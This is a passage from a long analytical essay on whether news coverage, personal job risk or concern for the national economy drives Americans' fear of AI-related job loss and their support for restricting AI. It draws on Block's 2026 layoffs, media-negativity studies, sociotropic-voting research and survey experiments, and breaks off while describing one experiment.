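Laid-off workers' acquaintances can spread a story to only a limited number of people. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it was cutting more than 4,000 jobs, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason. If each of those workers knew 611 people, the average that McCormick and colleagues estimated, and none of their circles overlapped, about 2.4 million people would know someone Block let go, fewer than 1% of American adults. Almost everyone else who heard about the cuts must have got the story from the news, directly or secondhand.

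### National beliefs and personal ones

News matters most for what people believe about strangers. A claims processor can judge her own prospects from how busy her team is, what her manager tells her and how many mistakes the new software makes, but she can't observe whether AI is displacing paralegals in Texas.

In a 1992 study of unemployment, the political scientist Diana Mutz found that people drew on news coverage to judge the national situation and on experience to judge their own. She later called the first process "impersonal influence", because it works through beliefs about strangers. It could help explain the gap that Quinnipiac University found between people's expectations for the country's jobs and for their own.

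The division holds only under certain conditions. A worker whose employer hasn't bought any AI software has no relevant experience to draw on, so she may judge even her own risk by what she reads. The amount of coverage also matters. In *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, Mutz (1994) found that heavy coverage of unemployment made people more likely to generalize from their own experience to the whole country. It also seemed to strengthen the effect of that experience on how they rated the president. Someone who loses her job during a month of stories about AI layoffs may see herself as one case of a national problem, when she might otherwise have put it down to bad luck.

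Workers' worry about their own jobs also varies separately from their worry about society. *What is Work For?* (2026) grouped 6,224 people by what they valued in a job. Those who saw work mainly as a transaction were the most anxious about AI's effect on society. Those who cared most about status worried more about their own jobs and less about society. The survey didn't test whether news caused the difference.

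### How much bad news attracts attention

In a 2006 study of Britain, the political scientist Stuart Soroka found that both the press and the public reacted more strongly when the economy got worse than when it improved. If unemployment rises by a percentage point and then falls by the same amount, people may end up gloomier than they started.

*Negativity and Misinformation* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2026) compared more than 20 years of transcripts from six US broadcasters with unemployment figures. Inaccurate coverage also tended to give negative information too much weight. Journalists can create a wrong overall picture from correct reports if they cover most of the bad months and few of the good ones. Stories about AI and jobs may have the same problem, because a company announces 4,000 layoffs on one day, while nobody announces the data-center construction jobs that contractors fill a few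 at a time.

Readers also contribute by choosing what to click on. From 2013 to 2015, the website Upworthy tested its headlines by randomly showing visitors different versions for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, with about 53,700 headlines and 205 million views. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

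Those are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, but words associated with fear reduced them. Robertson and colleagues suggested that fear may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private. If so, a story about one woman losing her job might attract more readers than a warning of mass unemployment, though the warning might get more shares. Upworthy specialized in clickbait, and its readers may not behave like newspaper readers.

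### How negative the coverage of AI is

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to classify 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Most were about AI, and the rest came from the same keyword search but had another main subject. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classified 498 articles by hand.

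| Coverage | Source | Share negative |
|---|---|---|
| North American, about AI | Piper and Pearman | 33% |
| North American, about something else | Piper and Pearman | 41% |
| Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern, about AI | Piper and Pearman | 13–15% |
| Danish, about AI in companies | Constructive Institute | 21% |

North American news about AI was more than twice as negative as AI news in the other three regions, and its articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. That gap shrank to five points when the researchers accounted for how negative the articles were in general. North American news about AI was also less negative than other North American news, so American readers seem to get a gloomy account of AI largely because their news is negative overall.

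The Danish articles were more often positive (47%) than negative, perhaps because a third of them were about companies' strategy and market position. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading US dailies were generally cautious about AI and wrote more about its current uses than about speculative futures. Their articles were more positive, though, when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

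None of these figures measures how often journalists link AI to job losses. Piper and Pearman's articles also end in September 2024, so they can't explain why Americans became more worried in 2025 and 2026.

Critics of jobs coverage have focused on stories about recent graduates. In an analysis for the media watchdog FAIR, which Truthdig carried as *About That ‘AI Job Apocalypse’*, Conor Smyth argued that news organizations had blamed AI for weak graduate hiring on little evidence and played down tariffs and cuts in federal jobs. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss* lists ABC, CBS, the New York Times and Axios among the outlets he criticized. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed support the AI explanation more than Smyth allowed, though they don't show that AI caused the weak hiring.

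Journalists may also repeat employers' explanations without testing them. *Mapping the relationship between journalistic discourse, tech industry layoffs and artificial intelligence* examined long articles about layoffs in the technology industry and found that their writers did not question AI's role in the cuts. It also concluded that the coverage had emboldened other chief executives to cut jobs. That is plausible, but a study of articles can't show why executives cut jobs.

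### Block's 4,000 layoffs

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced its job cuts on February 26, 2026. In its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Block told investors that it would shrink "from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000" after a strong year. Banking Dive quoted co-founder and chief executive Jack Dorsey's explanation: "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". The letter also gave other reasons, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Block wanted a flatter structure and clearer accountability. Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day.

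Some of the coverage made the link to AI more direct than Dorsey had. He had written that a smaller team could do more with better tools, while Banking Dive wrote that Block would use AI to replace the people it cut. Two days after the announcement, the headline *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (Estrada, 2026) presented the company's explanation as a fact about one woman. Fortune (2026) wrote that the cuts vindicated some of the fears of "AI doomers". It published at least four articles about the layoffs in just over a week, and a reader who saw all four could easily have thought there was a wave of layoffs, much as Nora counted Ruth's layoff three times.

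Other journalists doubted the explanation almost at once. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) used the term "AI-washing" for presenting ordinary cost cutting as the result of AI. Small (2026) pointed out in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* that Block's staff had grown from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and that its share price had fallen 40% since early 2025. Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, but said that this explanation alone missed much of the complexity.

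*Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, told critics to look at the data. She said that gross profit per employee had risen from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026. The last increase is weak evidence about AI, because Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% and was cutting about 40% of its staff. Those two changes would almost double gross profit per employee (1.18 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.97), whatever the reason for the cuts. Ahuja's other example is more relevant. She said that a certain risk model used to take a full quarter to build, and that it took a fraction of that time with the new tools.

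Evidence from the following months didn't settle the matter. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that the company had rehired about four people, one of whom it had laid off because of a "clerical error". Four out of 4,000 is too few to show that Block had misjudged what it needed. Current and former employees insisted that AI couldn't do their jobs, according to a report summarized in AInauten's *Current and former Block workers say AI can’t do their jobs*. They knew the work better than any outsider, but few people would readily say that software could do their job.

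In August, Dorsey said that Block was releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone, as Adams reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026). Block's third-quarter gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier, and its adjusted operating income rose 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

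These results show that Block could grow with far fewer people. But we would expect the same results whether AI had taken over their work or Block had never needed so many of them. It would be more informative to know whether the company made its deepest cuts in the teams where software had already taken over the most work.

Block then cut more jobs in November. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relied on reporting by Business Insider, said the notice to staff referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but didn't specifically mention AI. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that Dorsey had attributed the February layoffs to a chain of command that slowed down information. That reason fits the flatter structure in his original letter, but it is different from using better tools. The managers' job losses count as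 displacement only if software took over their work.

AI probably affected the size and timing of the February cuts. But Block had already laid off about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, and might well have made another large cut without AI. All of the February cuts are attributed harm, while the actual harm could be anything from a few of those jobs to most of them. A tally of employers' stated reasons, like Challenger's, could include all of the February cuts and none of the November ones, even if software played the same part in both.

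### Executives who forecast mass job loss

A forecast can create perceived harm before anyone has lost a job. Fortune connected Block's layoffs to a warning from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that widespread displacement of white-collar workers was 12 to 18 months away, and added that Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, agreed. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Dorsey predicted that many other companies would soon reorganize around AI as Block had.

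There are good reasons to take such people seriously. They see AI systems before the public does and know how quickly new versions improve. Some of them can make their own forecasts come true. Dorsey, for example, decides how many people Block employs. And warning of mass unemployment isn't obviously good for a company's business, because it invites regulation and public anger.

A frightening forecast may still be good for business, because it is also a claim about the product. If AI can do most office work, companies should buy it and investors should pay for it. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone an expert on how companies reorganize or how fast displaced workers find other jobs. "Widespread displacement" is so vague that it would be hard to prove Suleyman wrong. His 18 months run until about August 2027, so the low number of unemployment claims in November 2026 doesn't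 refute his forecast, though it doesn't support it either.

A reader can discount a forecast heavily and still become much more afraid. Suppose she expects AI to eliminate 5% of office jobs in the next five years, then reads an executive's forecast of 50%. If she gives that forecast one-third weight, her new estimate is 5 + ⅓ × (50 − 5), or 20%, four times what it was. Real readers may respond less. The forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment had little effect, although they predicted when the technology would arrive, not when jobs would be lost.

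Executives also make many optimistic statements about AI, and these may reach more people. In *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, Bose (2026) compared posts by ten technology leaders, investors and researchers who emphasized AI's opportunities with posts by ten journalists, analysts and critics who emphasized its harm to workers. The optimists' posts got 3.1 times as much engagement, measured as a weighted count of likes, reposts and quotes.

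The optimists also had far more followers, on average 6.7 million compared with 725,000 for the workers' side. Bose adjusted for this by dividing each post's engagement by the logarithm of the account's follower count, which left the optimists ahead by a ratio of 2.7. But the logarithms of the two averages differ by only about 16%, so this barely adjusts for audience size. Dividing by the averages instead reverses the result, giving the workers' side about three times as much engagement per follower. The optimists reached more people mainly because they had more followers. The comparison rests on 96 posts, and the difference didn't appear on Reddit or in a search of X for phrases such as "AI took my job".

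### When people think others are more easily influenced

Someone who feels safe from AI may still want the government to regulate it for other people's sake. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named one version of this idea the third-person effect, the belief that the media influence other people more than oneself. A woman who thinks violent films have no effect on her may still want to ban them because of what they might do to her neighbors.

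The nurse from the first section, who thinks his own job is secure, could reason similarly. He may trust himself to use ChatGPT sensibly but want rules to protect other people because he expects them to believe all its answers. A state legislator who isn't worried about AI may also support a restriction because she assumes the news has frightened her voters. If the nurse thinks only that other people's jobs are in danger, that isn't the third-person effect, because he is judging employers, not the influence of the media.

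The US evidence on ChatGPT doesn't support the prediction about regulation. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans. On average, people thought they could use ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others could. The larger this gap, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported programs to teach people to use it. That makes sense if they thought the problem was other people's lack of skill, which teaching might fix. The gap was related to how much people believed they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they actually knew.

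People also expected ChatGPT to benefit them more than others, which is closer to optimism about oneself than to fear for everyone else. The survey covered using a chatbot, not losing a job to one, so the third-person effect might still increase support for restrictions meant to protect jobs, but Chung and colleagues' results give no reason to assume it does.

### What readers choose and what actually happens

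People who already worry about AI can easily find plenty of alarming material. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) examined 8,263 posts, comments and replies about AI in the Reddit community "antiwork", where fear of replacement was among the main themes. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) classified only 2,304 posts (0.9%) in Reddit's education communities as being about AI displacing workers across society. If people who read such posts are more afraid for their jobs, the reason could be that frightened people seek the posts out. Experiments that assign political narratives about AI to people at random avoid this problem, but they can't show what people would have chosen to read.

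The measured effects are also small. One negative word in a headline adds three clicks for every 10,000 times the headline is shown, and a click doesn't mean the reader changed her mind. Small effects could add up over years of coverage, but readers also forget, and some see stories about companies that are hiring.

News coverage can reflect events as well as shape beliefs about them. Block's layoffs were real, whatever caused them. If more companies announce cuts on that scale and blame AI, news about AI and jobs will become more negative even if editors choose stories the same way. Readers who then become more worried will be reacting to real layoffs, but they will still be relying mostly on employers' explanations of the cause.

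## Whether people respond to their own risk or to the country's

People who want AI restricted but haven't lost work to it may fear for their own jobs, or they may think the whole country is losing jobs. Political scientists have disagreed since the late 1970s about which kind of belief affects votes.

### Votes that followed the national economy

Governing parties tend to do badly in recessions. Lockerbie (2006) wrote in *Economics and Politics* that before researchers used large surveys, most observers thought this was because people voted according to their own finances.

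Kinder and Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, tested that assumption with US election surveys from 1972, 1974 and 1976. Respondents answered questions about their own lives, such as whether anyone in the family had recently been unemployed, and about the country, such as whether business conditions were improving. After adjusting for party loyalty, Kinder and Kiewiet found that people's own economic troubles had little to do with how they voted for Congress, while their views of the national economy were related to their votes much more consistently. They had reached the same conclusion about personal troubles in an earlier paper, *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, which covered congressional elections from 1956 to 1976.

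They looked for exceptions and found few. Voters whose experience of unemployment had worsened between 1972 and 1974 were somewhat more likely to switch to the Democrats. Unemployment also seemed to affect presidential votes in 1972 and 1976, but the 1976 effect disappeared when they adjusted for age, race, sex and social class.

### Selfish reasons to care about the country's economy

"Sociotropic" describes the information people use, not whom they want to help. *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2021) quotes Kinder and Kiewiet's warning against equating it with "altruistic". For example, a farmer may study the forecast for the whole state but care only about his own field.

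A claims processor who has no interest in strangers' jobs may follow news about AI because it could reach her office in five years. Someone whose own job is safe may worry that mass unemployment would raise his taxes or drive customers away from his restaurant. Personal experience can also lead to concern for others. After losing her job, Ruth may want AI restricted so that nobody else goes through the same thing.

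### Why one survey can't separate the motives

Kramer argued in *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited* (1981, published as a journal article in 1983) that surveys like these can't show whether voters are responding to their own finances or to the nation's. The argument applies equally well to surveys about AI.

Suppose bad policy costs every voter $2,000 in one year and makes each a little less willing to support the government. In the same year, a salesman gets a $5,000 raise, and a teacher retires, which lowers her income by $20,000. A survey would record a gain of $3,000 for him and a loss of $22,000 for her. The difference comes entirely from the raise and the retirement, and neither person credits or blames the government for those. The $2,000 loss did affect their votes, but it was the same for both, so comparing them can't show its effect.

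The problem remains if policy affects some people more than others. In simplified form:

estimated effect = true effect × share of the variation in income changes that the government caused + distortion from party loyalty

Kramer worked through a case that he considered optimistic. The true effect was 0.5, the government caused a quarter of the variation, and researchers managed to account for half of the variation in party loyalty. The result was:

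estimated effect = 0.125 + 3.5 × r

Here r is the correlation between people's income changes and the part of their party loyalty that the researchers missed. If r is 0.05, the estimate is 0.30, but if r is −0.05, the estimate falls to −0.05, which would suggest that voters reward governments for making them poorer. So a tiny correlation can determine whether pocketbook voting seems to exist.

Questions about the national economy have a different flaw. Everyone who answers a survey in the same month lives in the same economy, so Kramer treated differences in how people describe it as errors of perception, many due to party loyalty. A loyal supporter of the president tends to say that the economy is doing well, so her answer will match her vote even if the economy had no influence on how she voted. *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025) quotes a later paper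 that goes further, arguing that people mostly fit their view of the economy to their vote and that nearly all the remaining variation is random noise.

Comparing elections over time avoids these problems but can't separate the two motives, because in a recession most people's own prospects worsen along with the country's.

The same objection applies to AI. On any given day, the number of American jobs lost to AI is the same for everyone who answers a poll. If people who expect heavy job losses are more likely to want restrictions, that expectation may be the reason. But people who dislike AI for other reasons may both predict heavy losses and support restrictions because of that dislike.

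Kramer didn't think voters were purely selfish. He suggested studying people whose interests conflict with the country's, such as workers in industries that compete with imports. He also warned against stretching "sociotropic" to include concern for one's fellow workers. An autoworker who votes for tariffs helps other autoworkers as well as himself, so under that broader definition almost any selfish vote would count as sociotropic.

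### Judging the country by people like oneself

Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg argued in *Mecro-Economic Voting* (2014) that voters in the same country might see the national economy differently because they learn about it from the circumstances of people similar to themselves. People's numerical estimates of the unemployment rate reflected how others like them were doing. The estimates were also correlated with votes.

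People's beliefs about the country may strongly reflect their own risk. If claims processors hear mostly about other claims processors, they will think AI is taking more jobs nationally whenever it takes jobs like theirs. A pollster would record this as a view about the nation, although it better reflects the processors' own prospects. In the Danish study of job losses, people often shared an industry or occupation with their friends of friends, so even those who weighed all the news equally were hearing from an unrepresentative group.

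### Opposition to trade among people it did not harm

Opposition to free trade is the closest precedent for opposition to AI among people who haven't lost work to it. Most Americans work in industries that neither export nor compete with imports, yet many oppose free trade. Mansfield and Mutz (2009) asked in *Support for Free Trade* whether opponents were protecting their own incomes.

The study used a 2004 telephone survey and a 2007 online survey of Americans who were working or temporarily out of work. It matched each person's industry to its imports, exports and tariffs, and used the average wage in their occupation as a measure of skill. If people judged trade by their own interests, workers in industries facing heavy import competition should have been more hostile to trade, and those in highly paid occupations more favorable. Neither group's views differed clearly from those of other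 workers.

Mansfield and Mutz also asked respondents to rate, on separate five-step scales, how much trade had helped or hurt the US economy and their own family. The first two rows of the table show how much support for trade rose with each step toward "helped a lot", when the calculation included both answers.

| | 2004 survey | 2007 survey |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the national question | +0.30 on a five-point scale | +0.26 on a four-point scale |
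| One step on the family question | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Variation in support explained before adding either question | 8% | 7% |
| Variation explained after adding only the national question | 25% | 45% |

Mansfield and Mutz concluded that people's views about trade depended much more on its perceived effect on the country than on self-interest. They attributed this to people finding it hard to connect their own lives to a policy, not to generosity. A man who loses his job may blame his boss or bad luck, while a report of rising national unemployment leads him to think about the government.

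The table supports self-interest more than that conclusion suggests. In 2004, a one-step difference in answers to the family question mattered almost as much as a one-step difference on the national question. The family question explained less overall because the most common answer was that trade had made no difference to the family. People who believed trade had affected them seem to have responded accordingly.

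Kramer's objection also applies, because someone who dislikes free trade for other reasons may say that it hurts the country. Mansfield and Mutz replied that, in earlier research, news coverage changed people's beliefs about the nation without directly changing their policy opinions. They also cited surveys that followed the same people over time and found that changes in such beliefs affected political preferences. Most of that research was about unemployment and the economy, not trade. The jump from 7% to 45% may also be partly due to wording, since "Has trade hurt the country?" is similar to "Should the government discourage trade?"

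Mansfield and Mutz's finding about labor unions doesn't depend on questions about the economy. In the 2004 survey, people with a union member at home were about 35% more likely to oppose trade consistently, even after adjustments for industry and wage. Most union members in the two surveys worked in education and other fields where imports are not a threat. Mansfield and Mutz thought these members had probably picked up the view from their unions, most of which opposed free trade agreements. A teachers' union that campaigns against AI could persuade members whose own jobs are safe.

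Severe personal harm can still change opinions. The Public Affairs Council's *Why People Are Afraid of Free Trade* describes later research by Mansfield and colleagues, in which hostility to trade rose during the Great Recession, especially among people who had lost their jobs. But even in industries facing import competition, noneconomic attitudes had a larger effect on views of trade than unemployment did. In the 2007 survey, people who thought less of other ethnic groups, or wanted the United States to stay out of world affairs, were more opposed to trade. These attitudes have no obvious equivalent in opposition to American-made AI. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the trade precedent to AI.

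### Fear for jobs in general and for one's own career

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organization, asked more than 1,500 American workers about AI's effect on the country's workers and on their own careers. According to EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 42% called AI a threat to jobs in general, while 24% called it a threat to their own career. So at least 18% of those surveyed saw AI as a threat to other people's jobs but not to their own career.

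Fewer people agreed with the career statement than with the national one even though it set a lower standard, so the wording doesn't explain the gap. The career statement was only that AI "could harm" their opportunities or job satisfaction, while the national one was that AI threatened to "significantly reduce" the availability or quality of jobs. Slightly more people saw AI as an opportunity for their own career (31%) than for workers in general (28%). The main difference was that more people expected AI to have little effect on their own career (38%) than on jobs in general (24%).

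People's fears that AI threatens others and that it threatens themselves seem to have some of the same causes. Both fears were more common among people who thought that good jobs were hard to find, that America no longer valued hard work, or that their own career had gone badly. If general pessimism is behind both fears, it may be a mistake to ask which one makes people want restrictions.

EIG also found that people who didn't use AI were 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their career. Hartley and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, rated their risk of losing a job to AI higher if they used it at work. These findings may be compatible, because EIG also counted use at home and asked people to choose one statement. A programmer who thinks AI might either double her pay or eliminate her job could choose "opportunity" in EIG's survey and still report a high probability of losing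 her job in Hartley and colleagues' survey.

The gap between personal and national fear varies by country. *What is Work For?* measured the two on separate scales in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of four countries in June and July 2026. In the United States and Britain, workers thought AI was worse for society than for themselves. In Denmark and India, they thought it was worse for themselves. If the American gap came only from a universal tendency to be optimistic about oneself, it should have appeared in all four countries. The Indian respondents were unusually well educated, since they had to be online, but the Danish sample was similar to the American one.

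The scales don't completely separate the two fears. The personal scale included AI's expected effect on the respondent's whole industry and the chance that AI would "significantly change" the respondent's job, which could be a welcome change. The national scale included AI's effect on politics.

A poll can also appear to compare personal and national effects when it only measures views about the country. In the October 2026 survey that Berkowitz reported, people who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points, while those who doubted that it would create more jobs outnumbered those who expected it to by 30 points. Berkowitz described this as a gap between AI's collective and individual effects, but the jobs question didn't measure what people expected to happen to their own jobs.

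### Using ChatGPT and moving to the left

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided Kramer's problem by deciding at random who would use AI. In July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards they asked everyone about their jobs, AI and government policy.

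The researchers expected the ChatGPT group to become more afraid of losing their jobs and so to want more government help. On average, ChatGPT had no effect on this fear. People who used it were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Even so, they placed themselves further to the left politically and were clearly more supportive of government-funded training. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose, but the evidence for this was weaker.

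Haslberger and colleagues called this a sociotropic response. In their view, people who found ChatGPT useful expected to do well themselves but realized that others might not. They noted that the response could be partly self-interested, and cited research in which fear of crime made rich people in very unequal regions more supportive of redistribution.

The researchers had not registered this explanation before collecting the data, and they didn't ask whether participants had become more worried about other people. They inferred it because policy views changed while average fear for one's own job didn't. But the average doesn't show differences between groups. The table shows the share who thought they were likely to lose their job because their technology skills were weak or because someone with better skills would replace them.

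| Group | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Change in policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 10% | Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points out of 5 |
| Women | 13% | 7% | Support for unemployment benefits fell by about 0.3 points |
| No degree | 6% | 14% | Larger shifts toward government help and the left |
| Degree | 11% | 8% | Clear change only in support for training |

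Women became less afraid and supported unemployment benefits less, while men became slightly more afraid and supported them more. People without degrees became more afraid, and their policy views changed most. Self-interest would produce the same pattern, but it can't explain everything, because women moved to the left overall as much as men did, and fear of being replaced by the technology itself hardly changed in any group. The groups were also small, and several differences could be due to chance. Still, self-interest is a more plausible partial explanation than it seems from the averages alone.

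Everyone in the experiment had a ChatGPT account, but only 30% used it every week, and the software of mid-2023 could do far less than what companies use now. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that people may fear more for their own jobs as AI improves and spreads. The later surveys by Hartley and colleagues are consistent with that.

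### Who wants AI regulated

Another experiment varied which jobs were described as under threat. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave some people news about technology's effects on routine work, others news about its effects on white-collar work, and a comparison group unrelated material. If self-interest mattered, white-collar workers should have responded more strongly to the news about white-collar work. If people cared about jobs in general, either kind of news should have increased support for regulation.

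On average, the news had modest effects. People who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, and in the direction Heinrich and Witko had predicted. This may be because it takes some knowledge to see how a story about software applies to one's own work, much as Mansfield and Mutz argued about trade. But knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, and people who know about technology differ from others in many ways that could also explain their response.

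Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI did not differ by occupation. The comparison included people outside the labor force, who have no job to lose. Lundgren and Tallberg took this as a sign that people in all kinds of work share the same concerns about displacement.

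That is possible, but the question was only whether "AI requires regulation". People may have been thinking of deepfakes, surveillance or weapons, which threaten a retired person as much as a bookkeeper. Broad occupational categories are also a poor measure of exposure, because "professional" includes both translators and dentists.

People's own stakes did matter in another part of the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents pairs of imaginary regulations and asked them to choose one. People generally preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and those who expected AI to affect them personally preferred such rules more strongly. As with trade, occupation was a poor guide to opinion, and people's expectation of being affected was a better one. The reason may be that people judge their own interests differently than a researcher would, or that people who already distrust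 AI expect it to affect them.

Political beliefs may matter more than either kind of risk. NatCen, a British social research organization, cited research suggesting that ideology influences support for AI regulation more than self-interest or expected benefits to society do. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship with ideology across the seven countries they studied.

*New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, by Grant, Green and Evans, may offer the most direct comparison. They designed surveys in Britain and the United States to compare the influence of AI at a person's own workplace with the influence of concern about the national economy, the labor market and democracy. They presented the project at a conference in 2025, but their abstract contains no results.

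### Why Danes seemed more self-interested

The Danish study found that news of job losses among friends of friends affected people mainly by making them worry about themselves. The study's design made national concerns hard to detect, so this finding does not necessarily conflict with the sociotropic view. Alt and colleagues compared Danes with one another in the same year. If every Dane had become worried about the country when unemployment tripled, everyone's answers would have changed together and the comparison would have missed the change, just as the comparison in Kramer's example missed the $2,000. The study's test of support for the governing parties was too imprecise to settle the question.

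The Danish results are therefore good evidence that people respond to their own risk, but weak evidence that they don't respond to the country's. Surveys about AI, by contrast, record what people believe about the country, but not what they heard or from whom.

People's responses may also depend on the source of the news and the policy in question. A story from an acquaintance in the same occupation can help someone judge their own job, while Mutz found that people relied on news coverage to judge the nation. Unemployment insurance pays the person who loses a job, so its personal value is easy to see. A claims processor would have difficulty working out whether a ban on new data centers would save her job.

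When most workers support a restriction on AI, fear for their present careers can't be the only reason. Only 24% of the workers EIG surveyed thought AI threatened their career. Even if all of them backed the restriction, more than half of its supporters would have to come from the other 76%. Those supporters may be worried about strangers, their children or themselves in later life, or they may object to AI for reasons unrelated to work.

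### How to tell concern for others from fear for one's children or future

Pollsters usually ask about "your job" and "jobs in the country". They could add questions about the respondent's children, and about the respondent's own work in one, five and fifteen years. Different motives should be strongest in different groups:

| Motive | Comparison that would help reveal it |
|---|---|
| Concern for others | Retired people without children, who hear about many layoffs or few |
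| Fear for one's children | Parents and childless people of the same age and occupation |
| Fear for oneself later | Workers five years from retirement and workers thirty years from it, in the same occupation |

These comparisons would still be imperfect. Parents differ from childless people in other ways too, and a retired person may worry about a nephew, or about a pension that depends on other people's wages.

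An experiment could test the motives more directly. Researchers could describe a proposal to limit AI in offices and add a randomly chosen promise that the government would replace any income AI cost the respondent, the respondent's children or all other workers. A comparison group would read no promise. Suppose 60% of the comparison group supported the limit, compared with 56% of those promised protection for their own income and 42% of those promised protection for other workers. Concern about other people's losses would then seem to matter more than fear for one's own income. Party loyalty and dislike of AI couldn't explain the difference, because chance would determine which version each person read.

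But some people want to keep their job even if their income is safe. In *What is Work For?*, 20% of workers said they would not quit for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Such people might still want AI limited after reading that their own income was safe, and researchers could mistake this for concern about others. The promise would have to cover the work as well as the pay, for example by guaranteeing that the respondent could keep the same job until retirement.

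Researchers should also interview the same people again a year or two later. Self-interest becomes a more likely explanation if a worker starts to support restrictions only after layoffs at a similar company and a rise in her fear for her own future, and a less likely one if her support rises while her view of her own prospects stays the same. Interviewers would need to ask about her own job first, because a question about national job losses could make her more worried about it.

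## Whether believing that AI takes jobs makes people want it restricted

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most think the government should do more about AI. Expecting job losses may make people want the government to act, but people also worry about fake videos, electricity bills and losing control of the technology, so many might want stricter rules even if they thought every job was safe. To find out how much beliefs about jobs matter, researchers have shown randomly chosen people different information about AI, then asked them what the government should do.

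### What Americans want the government to do

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers.

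These answers don't show how many people want AI restricted. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to slow it down, and protecting workers could mean restricting AI or compensating the workers.

In March, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Many also wanted regulation unrelated to employment. For AI-generated images and audio in political ads, 38% wanted the government to ban them and 45% wanted it to require disclosure, a total of 83%. The published results include no question about compensating displaced workers, so they can't show whether people would prefer compensation to regulation.

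In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs and 74% wanted more regulation, so at least 44% must have held both views. But in April 2025, 69% wanted more regulation and only 56% expected fewer jobs, so at least 13% wanted more regulation without expecting job losses. Over the next year, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, while the share wanting more regulation rose by only five. This is weak evidence that the belief has little effect, because many of the people who became pessimistic about jobs may have already wanted more regulation.

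Party loyalty also makes these answers harder to interpret. About three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, so some people may have been judging him as much as the technology.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to kill everyone. If he wanted AI restricted, it would be hard to tell how much each fear contributed.

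### A politician's warning about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a political message about jobs makes people want the government to act. The survey covered 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who warned that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement that predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A third group read a statement that combined the two, and a comparison group read no statement.

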